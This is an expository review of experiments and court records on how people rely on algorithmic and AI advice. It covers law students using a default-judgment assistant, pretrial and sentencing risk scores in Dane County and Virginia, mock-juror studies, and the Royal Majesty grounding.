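People can change their judgment after receiving advice for reasons other than weakness. They may defer to the adviser, adopting a view because the adviser holds it, or they may be persuaded because they find the argument good. They may also be indifferent, with no firm view or no interest in the question, so that almost any prompt could change their answer. Some experimental designs can help separate these explanations.

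| Change to the experiment | If people defer | If an argument persuades them | If they are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the argument | Influence stays | Influence falls | Influence stays |
| Discredit the adviser | Influence falls | Influence mostly stays | Influence stays |
| Test again later on new dilemmas | Influence probably fades | Influence can last | Influence fades |

Because Wolff changed only the adviser's label, the experiment cannot show whether people deferred equally to humans and machines, found the same argument equally good from either, or did not care about the question.

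Krügel's group removed the argument from ChatGPT's advice and found that the advice was just as influential, which is evidence against persuasion. In their earlier experiments, discrediting the human adviser removed the influence, as one would expect if people were deferring, but discrediting the algorithm did not. Participants either did not care whether the algorithm was trustworthy or still trusted it. The lasting shifts that Lyu's group found look more like persuasion. Lyu's participants had discussed 20 dilemmas at length, whereas Krügel's had read a few sentences. A short recommendation may mainly settle a hard choice, while a long conversation can give people reasons that they keep.

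If people follow advice for its reasons, they should also care whether those reasons match their own values. Park's group tested this by showing participants three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. The group used a questionnaire to work out which option each participant's values favoured. The first adviser recommended that option for reasons that matched the participant's values, and the second recommended it for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the other option. Participants chose the third adviser as the one they wanted to ask 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second.

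Park and colleagues suggest that people value a different perspective based on what they care about. But the questionnaire did not record what participants would have decided, and some may have preferred the third adviser's recommendation. Those participants had only one adviser to choose, while participants who preferred the other recommendation could divide their choices between two. Those two advisers differed only in their reasons, and participants showed no significant preference between them. The experiment also does not show whether matching reasons would have changed participants' judgments, because they were choosing whom to ask.

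A better test would record each person's first judgment and confidence, then vary the quality of the argument separately from the recommendation. It could also give some participants a recommendation they know came from a coin toss. People who follow the coin as readily as the adviser are probably indifferent. Those who ignore the coin but follow the adviser whatever the argument are deferring. If people follow good arguments more often than bad ones, the arguments are at least part of the reason they follow the advice.

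## Experiments with simulated court and government decisions

Researchers have simulated well-defined legal tasks, such as finding a date in a file, and value-laden ones with no agreed right answer, such as sentencing an offender. Their experiments, mostly with law students and lay people, allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of decision within one field.

### Checking claims in debt cases

When someone who is sued over a debt does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so usually only the court's staff check the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had defects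 that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

The researchers then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1 and tested it with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, the students had up to ten minutes per real case to decide whether it met seven requirements. One requirement was that the claim state the date of the debtor's last payment, support that date with sworn evidence, and reach the court within four years of the payment. Some randomly chosen students also saw the assistant's recommendations.

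On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 12.8 seconds faster (25.9%). The share of wrong answers fell from about 12% to about 6%. The table leaves out two requirements that every case met.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
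| Balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% (not significant) |
| Amounts match across documents | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The assistant's citations were meant to make its claims quick to check. The files averaged 55 pages. For each requirement, the software retrieved the most relevant pages, and the model picked out the quotations and tables it needed. The software then searched for each of these in the original documents and discarded any it could not find. The model then produced a recommendation and an explanation based on the quotations that remained. A student might see that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, along with the sentence giving that date and a link to the highlighted page, and could then check the date by reading one sentence instead of searching the file.

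The assistant saved the most time on requirements that involved searching several pages for a specific fact, and less on the chain of owners, which took more reasoning. This fits the theory that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut working time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries of the complaints improved neither speed nor quality.

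No group in the Los Angeles study received recommendations without citations, so the study cannot show how much the citations contributed. The accuracy figures also do not show that students checked anything. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so a student who accepted every recommendation would have done nearly as well as the aided students, who were right about 94% of the time. A quotation can confirm that a document contains a statement, but another page may contradict it. When the assistant reports that evidence is missing, there may be nothing to quote.

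Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which is better evidence that they checked its recommendations. They followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, which Worledge and colleagues count as over-reliance. This happened only a few times for each requirement, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed it. The count is approximate because it compares different students, and some of the aided students might have made the same mistakes alone.

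Even these requirements left some room for interpretation. The researchers took the majority view of three trained assistants as the correct answer, and pairs of assistants disagreed about the last payment date in 12% of cases. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which could change which claims pass.

### Predicting what defendants will do

Researchers can check a risk score against the known outcomes of old cases, which a judge cannot do when she reads the score for a current case. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants released before trial had missed court or been arrested again. Each participant read 25 short profiles and gave a probability in steps of 10%. About half of the participants also saw a risk score that the researchers had built to resemble those used in US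 courts.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence with a version of the weight of advice, adapted because no participant gave a prediction both before and after seeing the score. For each defendant, they used the average prediction of participants who did not see the score as the first estimate and the average prediction of those who did as the final one. The score's influence averaged 0.61, so participants gave it more weight than their own judgment.

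They would have done better to give it even more. Green and Chen measured accuracy with a reward that falls with the square of the error:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again, and 0 otherwise. Participants without the score averaged 0.756, those with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone averaged 0.807. These differences are small, and the task was hard. About 30% of released defendants in the full data missed court or were arrested again. If the profiles were typical, someone who answered 30% every time would have averaged about 0.79, slightly more than the participants who had the score.

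It is difficult to say which of these participants over-relied on the score. About three in ten defendants with a score of 30% are expected to be arrested, so a single arrest does not show that the score was wrong. Researchers can only judge whether people gave the scores the right weight over many cases, and by that standard these participants gave them too little. They also judged poorly when to depart from the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be.

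In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) seem to have found much less influence. They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 real defendants from Florida would commit a crime within two years. Participants answered, saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. They changed their answer in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6%.

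That figure understates reliance, because participants had already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases, or 72%. In the other 1,458 cases, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. The remaining 50 changes were away from the advice. The researchers had also told participants that the program was right only 68% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, so they too would have done better to copy the advice.

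Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted that a defendant would not reoffend, as they had expected because criminal law presumes innocence. But participants disagreed with that kind of advice much more often, so it had more chances to change their minds. The study's totals suggest that, per disagreement, participants yielded more readily to advice that a defendant would reoffend. That advice removed 80 of 309 disagreements (26%), while advice that a defendant would not reoffend removed 210 of 1,149 (18%).

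The influence of 0.61 and the switch rate of 23% are not directly comparable. Green and Chen's participants could move part of the way toward the score, while Grgić-Hlača's had to keep or reverse their answer. Green and Chen also showed the score before participants committed to an answer.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Setting bail requires forecasting a defendant's risk and judging how much risk justifies jailing someone. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that participants in studies like these usually make only the forecast. Green and Chen examined both steps in a 2021 experiment, in which 2,140 lay people took part in simulations of either pretrial release or government loans.

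The risk score made participants' forecasts more accurate, but it also changed the decisions they made at a given level of perceived risk. In the pretrial simulation, participants who saw the score reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan simulation, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

If two groups of officials all believe that an applicant has a 20% chance of failing to repay, but the group that has seen a score refuses the loan more often, the difference cannot come from their forecasts. The officials who saw the score are giving more weight to the risk of losing money and less to the good that the loan might do. Neither group is making a factual error, so this is not over-reliance. But a government that introduced a score to improve its forecasts would have changed its lending policy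 without deciding to.

People's decisions may have changed without any shift in their values. Someone who trusts an estimate has good reason to act on it more firmly than on a vague impression, which could explain why people who saw the score reacted more strongly to differences in defendants' risk. This explains the loan result less well, because a more trustworthy estimate is no reason to be more cautious overall.

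### Deciding guilt

Whether a defendant committed a crime is a question of fact, but jurors normally cannot confirm their answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward either guilt or innocence. Other volunteers had rated the statements beforehand, so the "correct" verdict was the one most lay readers would reach. Participants also saw a fictitious AI system's assessment, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

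One group saw the AI's view, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's view and confirmed or changed it. In each step, participants could rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high.

| Correct in the case with wrong AI advice | Saw AI's view first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
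| Confirming or changing the AI's view | 34.2% | 43.2% |

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice gave people little protection against wrong advice. The gap in the first row shows only that wrong advice did harm, because those who judged first had not yet seen it. Once they did, their accuracy also fell, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

When the AI's view was on the screen, only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong verdict, while 58 gave the correct answer and 67 chose "medium". Some of the 67 would have been unsure anyway, but the fall in accuracy suggests that wrong advice made many people doubt a verdict they would otherwise have reached. Counting only the participants who adopted the wrong verdict would miss this effect.

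In the second experiment, 260 participants judged nine clearer cases on a scale from 0 to 100. In the three cases where the AI's advice was wrong, people who had seen it gave judgments about 10 points closer to it than people who had not. The order again made no difference once the AI's view was on the screen, and about 30% of each group were then right in all three cases. Correct advice clearly improved judgments in the first experiment but barely did so in the second, probably because the cases were easy enough without it.

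Judging first may still help in other tasks. Agudo and colleagues cite *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, another 2019 paper by Green and Chen, as reporting that participants predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own prediction, then saw the score and revised it. Those participants could combine two rough estimates of a risk, whereas Agudo's participants had to choose between the witnesses and a system that contradicted them.

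A risk score might also influence decisions about guilt, which it does not address. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the court file can include an assessment of the defendant's risk of reoffending before the verdict. In *Justice at Risk?*, De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) gave 604 students and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service an assault case with a high-risk assessment, a low-risk assessment or no risk information. The information had no detectable effect on guilty verdicts or on how participants rated the evidence. However, participants who read that the defendant was low-risk found his claim of innocence more credible, and those who found it more credible were more likely to acquit.

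### Choosing a sentence

Sentencing is the most value-laden of these tasks. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments in Japan, where citizens help judges decide sentences in serious cases. Participants read about a killing and rated their preferred sentence from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). In one experiment, a woman had killed her husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the other, a man had killed his mother, who in one version was terminally ill and wanted to die.

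Participants also read that an experienced judge and an AI system trained on case law had reached opposite conclusions. For half of them, the judge favoured prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half this was reversed. Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because these seem to call for human understanding.

They found no such preference. Mitigating circumstances lowered the average rating by about 1.8 points in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second, but whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, swapping the two would have changed the average rating by no more than about half a point. The experiments recruited 1,735 and 1,731 people, but about half failed checks on whether they had read the case, leaving 787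 and 860 in the main analysis.

Watamura and colleagues infer that people deferred to the judge and the AI equally, but participants might instead have ignored both. The two recommendations always conflicted, so equal influences would have cancelled out and produced the same ratings as no influence. A group that received no recommendations, or one in which the judge and the AI agreed, would have distinguished between these explanations. Watamura and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues that suggests such recommendations do have some influence. Participants sentencing a defendant for robbery and murder deferred to both human experts and an AI, though more to the experts when they wanted a heavier sentence.

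The result is still evidence against strong algorithm aversion in sentencing, at least among these participants. If they had disregarded the AI and followed the judge, the ratings would have moved with the judge's recommendation.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A person may rely on the same system to different degrees depending on whom the advice concerns. In *Disparate Interactions*, when the risk score was lower than the average prediction of people who didn't see it, its influence was about the same for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than that average, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants were therefore more willing to raise their risk estimate in response to the score when the defendant was Black.

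The evidence for this pattern is moderate. In absolute terms, the score raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was statistically significant when Green and Chen analysed each prediction separately, but not quite significant when they compared averages for each defendant.

Participants also predicted a figure above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants in the data had more of both on average. The score already reflected this history, so participants were in effect counting it twice.

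Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term selective adherence for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants in their experiments assessed teachers and received a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance from either kind of adviser if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

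When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, had made civil servants more alert to the problem. Officials may be less prone to selective adherence than the public, or the scandal may have made them temporarily more careful.

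Selective adherence is hard to detect from overall rates of reliance. An agency's staff who follow 60% of recommendations overall could be following 70% of harsh recommendations about one group and 50% of those about another. Their decisions would then be unequal even if the system were equally accurate for both groups.

### What students and lay people can show about judges

Most of these experiments used lay people because judges are few and busy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues add that differences between judges in their experience of risk scores and in local attitudes to bail could distort the results. But lay people also differ from one another, and random assignment deals with both kinds of difference if there are enough participants. Agudo and colleagues cite Green and Chen's 2021 paper for the view that lay people and professionals behave alike, although all the participants in that experiment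 were lay people.

The Los Angeles study shows how much working conditions can matter. Without the assistant, the law students rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although the researchers found such defects in six. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend about four minutes. The attorneys might gain more from the assistant than the students did, or they might not have time to read its citations.

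Participants also have little reason to agree with a machine except that it might be right, while employees may have other reasons. In another experiment by Grgić-Hlača's group, participants did not become more responsive to advice when they were paid for correct predictions or told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled how often they changed their answers, from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. Each version had only 20 participants, but the result suggests that an employer could increase reliance without improving anyone's judgment.

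This may help explain why agreement is so much higher in some workplaces. Agudo and colleagues modelled their simulated trials on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and report that officials accept its assessment 96.8% of the time. An official who wants to change an assessment needs a second person's approval, so disagreeing takes more work. High agreement does not prove over-reliance, because officials may often have reached the same view themselves, as Grgić-Hlača's participants did in 72% of cases before they saw any advice.

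Experiments with lay people are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often judges follow advice. They can show that wrong advice can change a verdict, or that a score can change how people weigh risk. But these effects might be weaker in a judge who has handled hundreds of similar cases, or stronger in one who has stopped reading the files closely. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether reviewers still catch the assistant's mistakes once they use it every day.

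## Records of judges who use risk scores

Court records show how judges use risk scores in real cases. In the best-studied American courts, judges often depart from the recommendation that comes with the score, and seeing the score changes a small share of their decisions. The records seldom include judges' reasons, so researchers have had to measure the scores' influence indirectly.

### How a score enters the decision

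In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner (a judicial officer) holds a hearing shortly after an arrest. The commissioner can release the arrested person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail, which the person must deposit before going free. State law requires the commissioner to consider the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, along with factors such as community ties. The commissioner has a police officer's sworn account of the incident and hears from lawyers on both sides.

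The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A second step turns these forecasts into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that this step also takes into account the community's policies, values and resources.

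The recommendation reflects a value judgment about how much risk justifies requiring cash bail. A commissioner can therefore accept the forecast and reject the recommendation without making a factual error. State laws differ on which risks count. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that New York's law focuses on the risk of missing court, while Arizona and Iowa have judges consider the risk of new crimes too. In sentencing, the judge must also decide what punishment the offender deserves, which no forecast can settle.

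### Agreement and reliance in Dane County

PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in the county for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call", agreed to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and ordered the signature bond. A researcher would count this as agreement with the recommendation, but the official might have made the same decision without it.

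A randomised trial can show how often that happens. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the commissioner only if the case number was even. Imai and colleagues believe this was the first such trial of risk scores with real judges. The main published analyses cover 1,891 cases from its first year. The figures below come from the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

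| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Signature bond, where recommended | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail, where recommended | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bonds overall | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |

Decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time even when nobody in the courtroom had seen it. Both the tool and the court favoured signature bonds, which is enough to explain much of this agreement. They would have agreed in about 57% of cases even if their choices had been unrelated. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, gives 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen, but the rate calculated from the trial's own counts is 75.5%.

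The best measure of reliance here is the 5.6-percentage-point difference between the two groups in how often decisions departed from the recommendation. When judges were not shown the recommendation, their decisions departed from it in 30.1% of cases, so showing it removed roughly one disagreement in five. The margin of error allows for anything from about 6% to 32%. The estimate of one in five is close to the 23% switch rate that Grgić-Hlača's group found among lay people, although the trial could only compare groups of cases, not observe whether individual decisions changed.

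The number of signature bonds was the same in both groups, so the scores changed who had to pay without making the court harsher overall. In Green and Chen's loan simulation, by contrast, a score made people more cautious in general. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the scores led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

The trial may understate how much commissioners would rely on scores if they saw them in every case. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) point out that people like to treat similar cases consistently. Someone who sees scores in only half of her cases might ignore them entirely, or apply what she has learned from them to the other half. Either habit would shrink the difference between cases with and without scores. Raji and Liu's mathematical model and simulations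 show that this could happen, but not that it did. They also write that only one judge took part, whereas Griffin and colleagues refer to "commissioners". Either way, the results may reflect the habits of very few people.

### Counting errors when some outcomes are missing

To find out whether the scores improved decisions, researchers need to count how often judges gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and how often they imposed cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Only the first kind of error appears in the records, because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

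Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects other fields. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a lender that wanted to test an automated system on its old records. He could check the system's warnings about borrowers whom the loan officers had approved. But if the system favoured someone they had refused, there was no repayment history to check.

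Random assignment solves part of the problem. The two groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, even though nobody knows what that share is. In each group:

unnecessary bail = share who would behave well on a signature bond − share who received one and behaved well

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's cancels the unknown share. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of the group without scores received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% of the group with scores. Unnecessary bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points rarer with the scores. Signature bonds for people who went on to commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. The two kinds of error together fell by less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied a refined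 version of this method to slightly updated data and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

Following every recommendation would probably have led to more unnecessary bail. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the court imposed it in 25%. Whether the court's decisions were better overall depends on a value judgment about how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a mistaken signature bond. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the court's decisions were better if the first error counts at least 0.35 times as much as the second. For missed court dates, it had to count at least 1.63 times as much. Below those values, the data did not show whether the court or the tool was better.

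The final report on the trial, which Griffin and colleagues summarise, found larger shifts among people with high scores. Of those who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received a signature bond when the commissioner did not have the scores and 45% when the commissioner did. Yet new crimes, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. People with low and high scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the tool may have been poor at distinguishing who was likely to miss court. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested.

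If bail has so little effect on behaviour, commissioners could have followed every recommendation and the county's crime figures would hardly have changed. The unchanged outcomes therefore do not show that commissioners ignored the scores.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of them out of jail or prison, partly to make room for violent offenders. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points on a worksheet. If the total fell below a cutoff, a tick on the cover sheet showed that the offender was recommended for "alternative punishment", such as probation or a shorter jail term.

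Judges followed this recommendation in 44% of cases. To measure its influence, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in sentences could be attributed to the recommendation. Offenders who narrowly missed it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation therefore changed about 6 in 100 decisions near the cutoff, and many of the offenders whom judges spared from jail would have avoided it without the recommendation.

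Judges also became stricter with people who had no tick. As a result, the overall incarceration rate for non-violent offenders stayed the same, although the state had intended the score only to reduce sentences. A separate score for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, but average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction, perhaps because judges could use a low score to justify leniency. Counting how often judges followed recommendations would miss both effects.

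The non-violent score influenced sentences less over time. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges spared 45–50% of low-risk offenders from jail or prison in the early years and 35–40% by the 2010s. Judges may have decided that they learned little from the score (one in Virginia said of it, "I also don't go to psychics"), or it may have lost its novelty.

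This decline counts against the idea that excess trust will last longer in value-laden decisions because mistakes are harder to see. Judges received no regular proof that the score was wrong, yet they used it less over time. But they may never have trusted it much. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

### Overrides that are not forecasting errors

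Young offenders show why it is hard to tell whether a judge was mistaken to override a risk score. In Virginia's score, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added 9. Young people reoffend more often, so the points were reasonable as a forecast. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and seem less to blame. Among offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison.

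Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Incarceration of offenders under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4. A judge who departs from the score because she considers young offenders less to blame may agree completely with its forecast. Her override is neither algorithm aversion nor under-reliance, since the score does not measure blame.

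Other departures are harder to defend. Among offenders without a recommendation for leniency, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black offenders than white offenders with similar scores and guideline sentences. Judges' discretion allows both mercy toward teenagers and prejudice, and both appear in these records.

Besides the missing outcomes, the main obstacle to interpreting court records is that judges have aims other than prediction. Researchers who treat every sentence as a forecast will count a judge's mercy as a prediction error. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that replacing bail judges' decisions with an algorithm's could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. They chose bail partly because bail law gave judges few aims other than prediction. Stevenson and Doleac reply that judges' reluctance to jail young people probably affects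 bail decisions too, so such estimates may exaggerate how badly judges predict.

Some judges seem to be much better than others at overriding an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could do so. When they did, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so that 10% was only about six people.

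The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Most of these judges relied on the algorithm too little and would have made fewer forecasting errors by following it more often. In Dane County, by contrast, following every recommendation would have added unnecessary bail. Whether a high rate of overrides is harmful or protective may therefore depend on how good the court's tool is.

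### How modest the effects are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Part of their evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found that using risk tools was associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85).

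An odds ratio of 0.63 would be a substantial effect if it were reliable. A court that jailed half of its defendants would instead jail 39%. But Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the evidence as weak. Many studies of this kind compare a court before and after it adopts a tool. A county that adopts one because it wants fewer people in jail may change its bail policies at the same time, so the tool's apparent effect would include the effect of those changes. In Virginia, researchers found no fall in incarceration once they compared eligible offenders with others sentenced in the same period.

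Recommendations can also have a strong influence on close cases even when their average effect is modest. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Most defendants are probably not marginal, because the charge and criminal record point clearly one way, so the average effect across all cases could be much smaller. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, in which case judges could follow them without believing that they are more accurate than their own judgment.

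The conclusion about over-reliance is less certain than the one about average effects. Frequent overrides do not rule out over-reliance, because a judge could reject a quarter of all recommendations and still follow most of the bad ones. The trial provides better evidence, since seeing the recommendations did not significantly increase errors, even though the recommendations were harsher than the court's usual practice. But this evidence concerns only the forecast. If a score led a commissioner to give more weight to risk and less to liberty, counting errors would not show whether she had gone too far.

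The tools were also unlike most current AI systems. Most are weighted checklists built with old statistical methods, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one system in use, for parole in Pennsylvania, that relied on more advanced machine learning. They cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, measured as the chance that a tool will score a person who goes on to offend or miss court higher than one who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Virginia's score ranked offenders but did not give their likelihood of reoffending. Judges may have resisted these tools because the scores offered little information beyond the criminal record, and they might respond differently to a system that is more accurate or gives arguments for its conclusion.

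The working conditions of American judges also make overrides easy. In Virginia, judges had to give written reasons for sentencing outside the guidelines, but not for ignoring the risk score, which only widened the range of sentences that complied with the guidelines. Judges also have the authority to reject advice openly, and lawyers on both sides give them reasons to do so. A pilot with a fire warning has much less time and nobody arguing against the warning. Overrides are much rarer where they take more work, as they do for the prison officials in Catalonia.

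The records also do not always show whether the judge or a lawyer relied on the score. Most felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors had access to the score while they negotiated. In Dane County, both lawyers received the scores whenever the commissioner did. A recommendation could therefore affect the outcome by changing what a lawyer asked for, even if the judge ignored it.

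None of these studies observed judges using a language model, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss such models only as a future possibility. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the facts of the Dane County cases to Llama 3, an openly available model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices would have led to more unnecessary bail than the court's did. No judge saw its answers, so the test does not show whether a judge would have followed them. A language model can also summarise evidence or draft a ruling, so it could influence a judge in ways that a score from 1 to 6 cannot.

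## Accident reports, false legal citations and records of chatbot use

Evidence about reliance also comes from accident investigations, court penalties for lawyers who cite cases that do not exist, and AI companies' analyses of how people use their chatbots. The stakes in these cases are real, and many of them involve language models, which the studies of judges did not. But there is no comparison group, and a failure enters the record only if somebody notices it.

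### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a loose cable.

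The cable between the ship's GPS receiver and its antenna came loose about an hour after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognise this change, so it kept steering by the estimates as if they came from satellites. Over the next 33 hours or so, wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off course.

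The officers relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. It had usually sounded during earlier GPS problems. This time, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but took the coordinates from the GPS, so plotting could not reveal the error.

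They had plenty of other evidence:

| Evidence | What it could have revealed | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS screen | The positions no longer came from satellites | Read the coordinates from the same screen without noticing the letters |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The ship's true position | Treated it as a backup and did not compare it properly with the GPS |
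| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Left it on the harbour setting, which made it useless at sea |
| A buoy missing from where it should have been | The ship was not in the shipping lane | Told the captain they had passed it |
| High red lights to the left of the ship | Nantucket was much too close | Acknowledged the lookouts' report and did nothing |
| Blue and white water ahead | A possible shoal | Acknowledged the lookout's report and did nothing |

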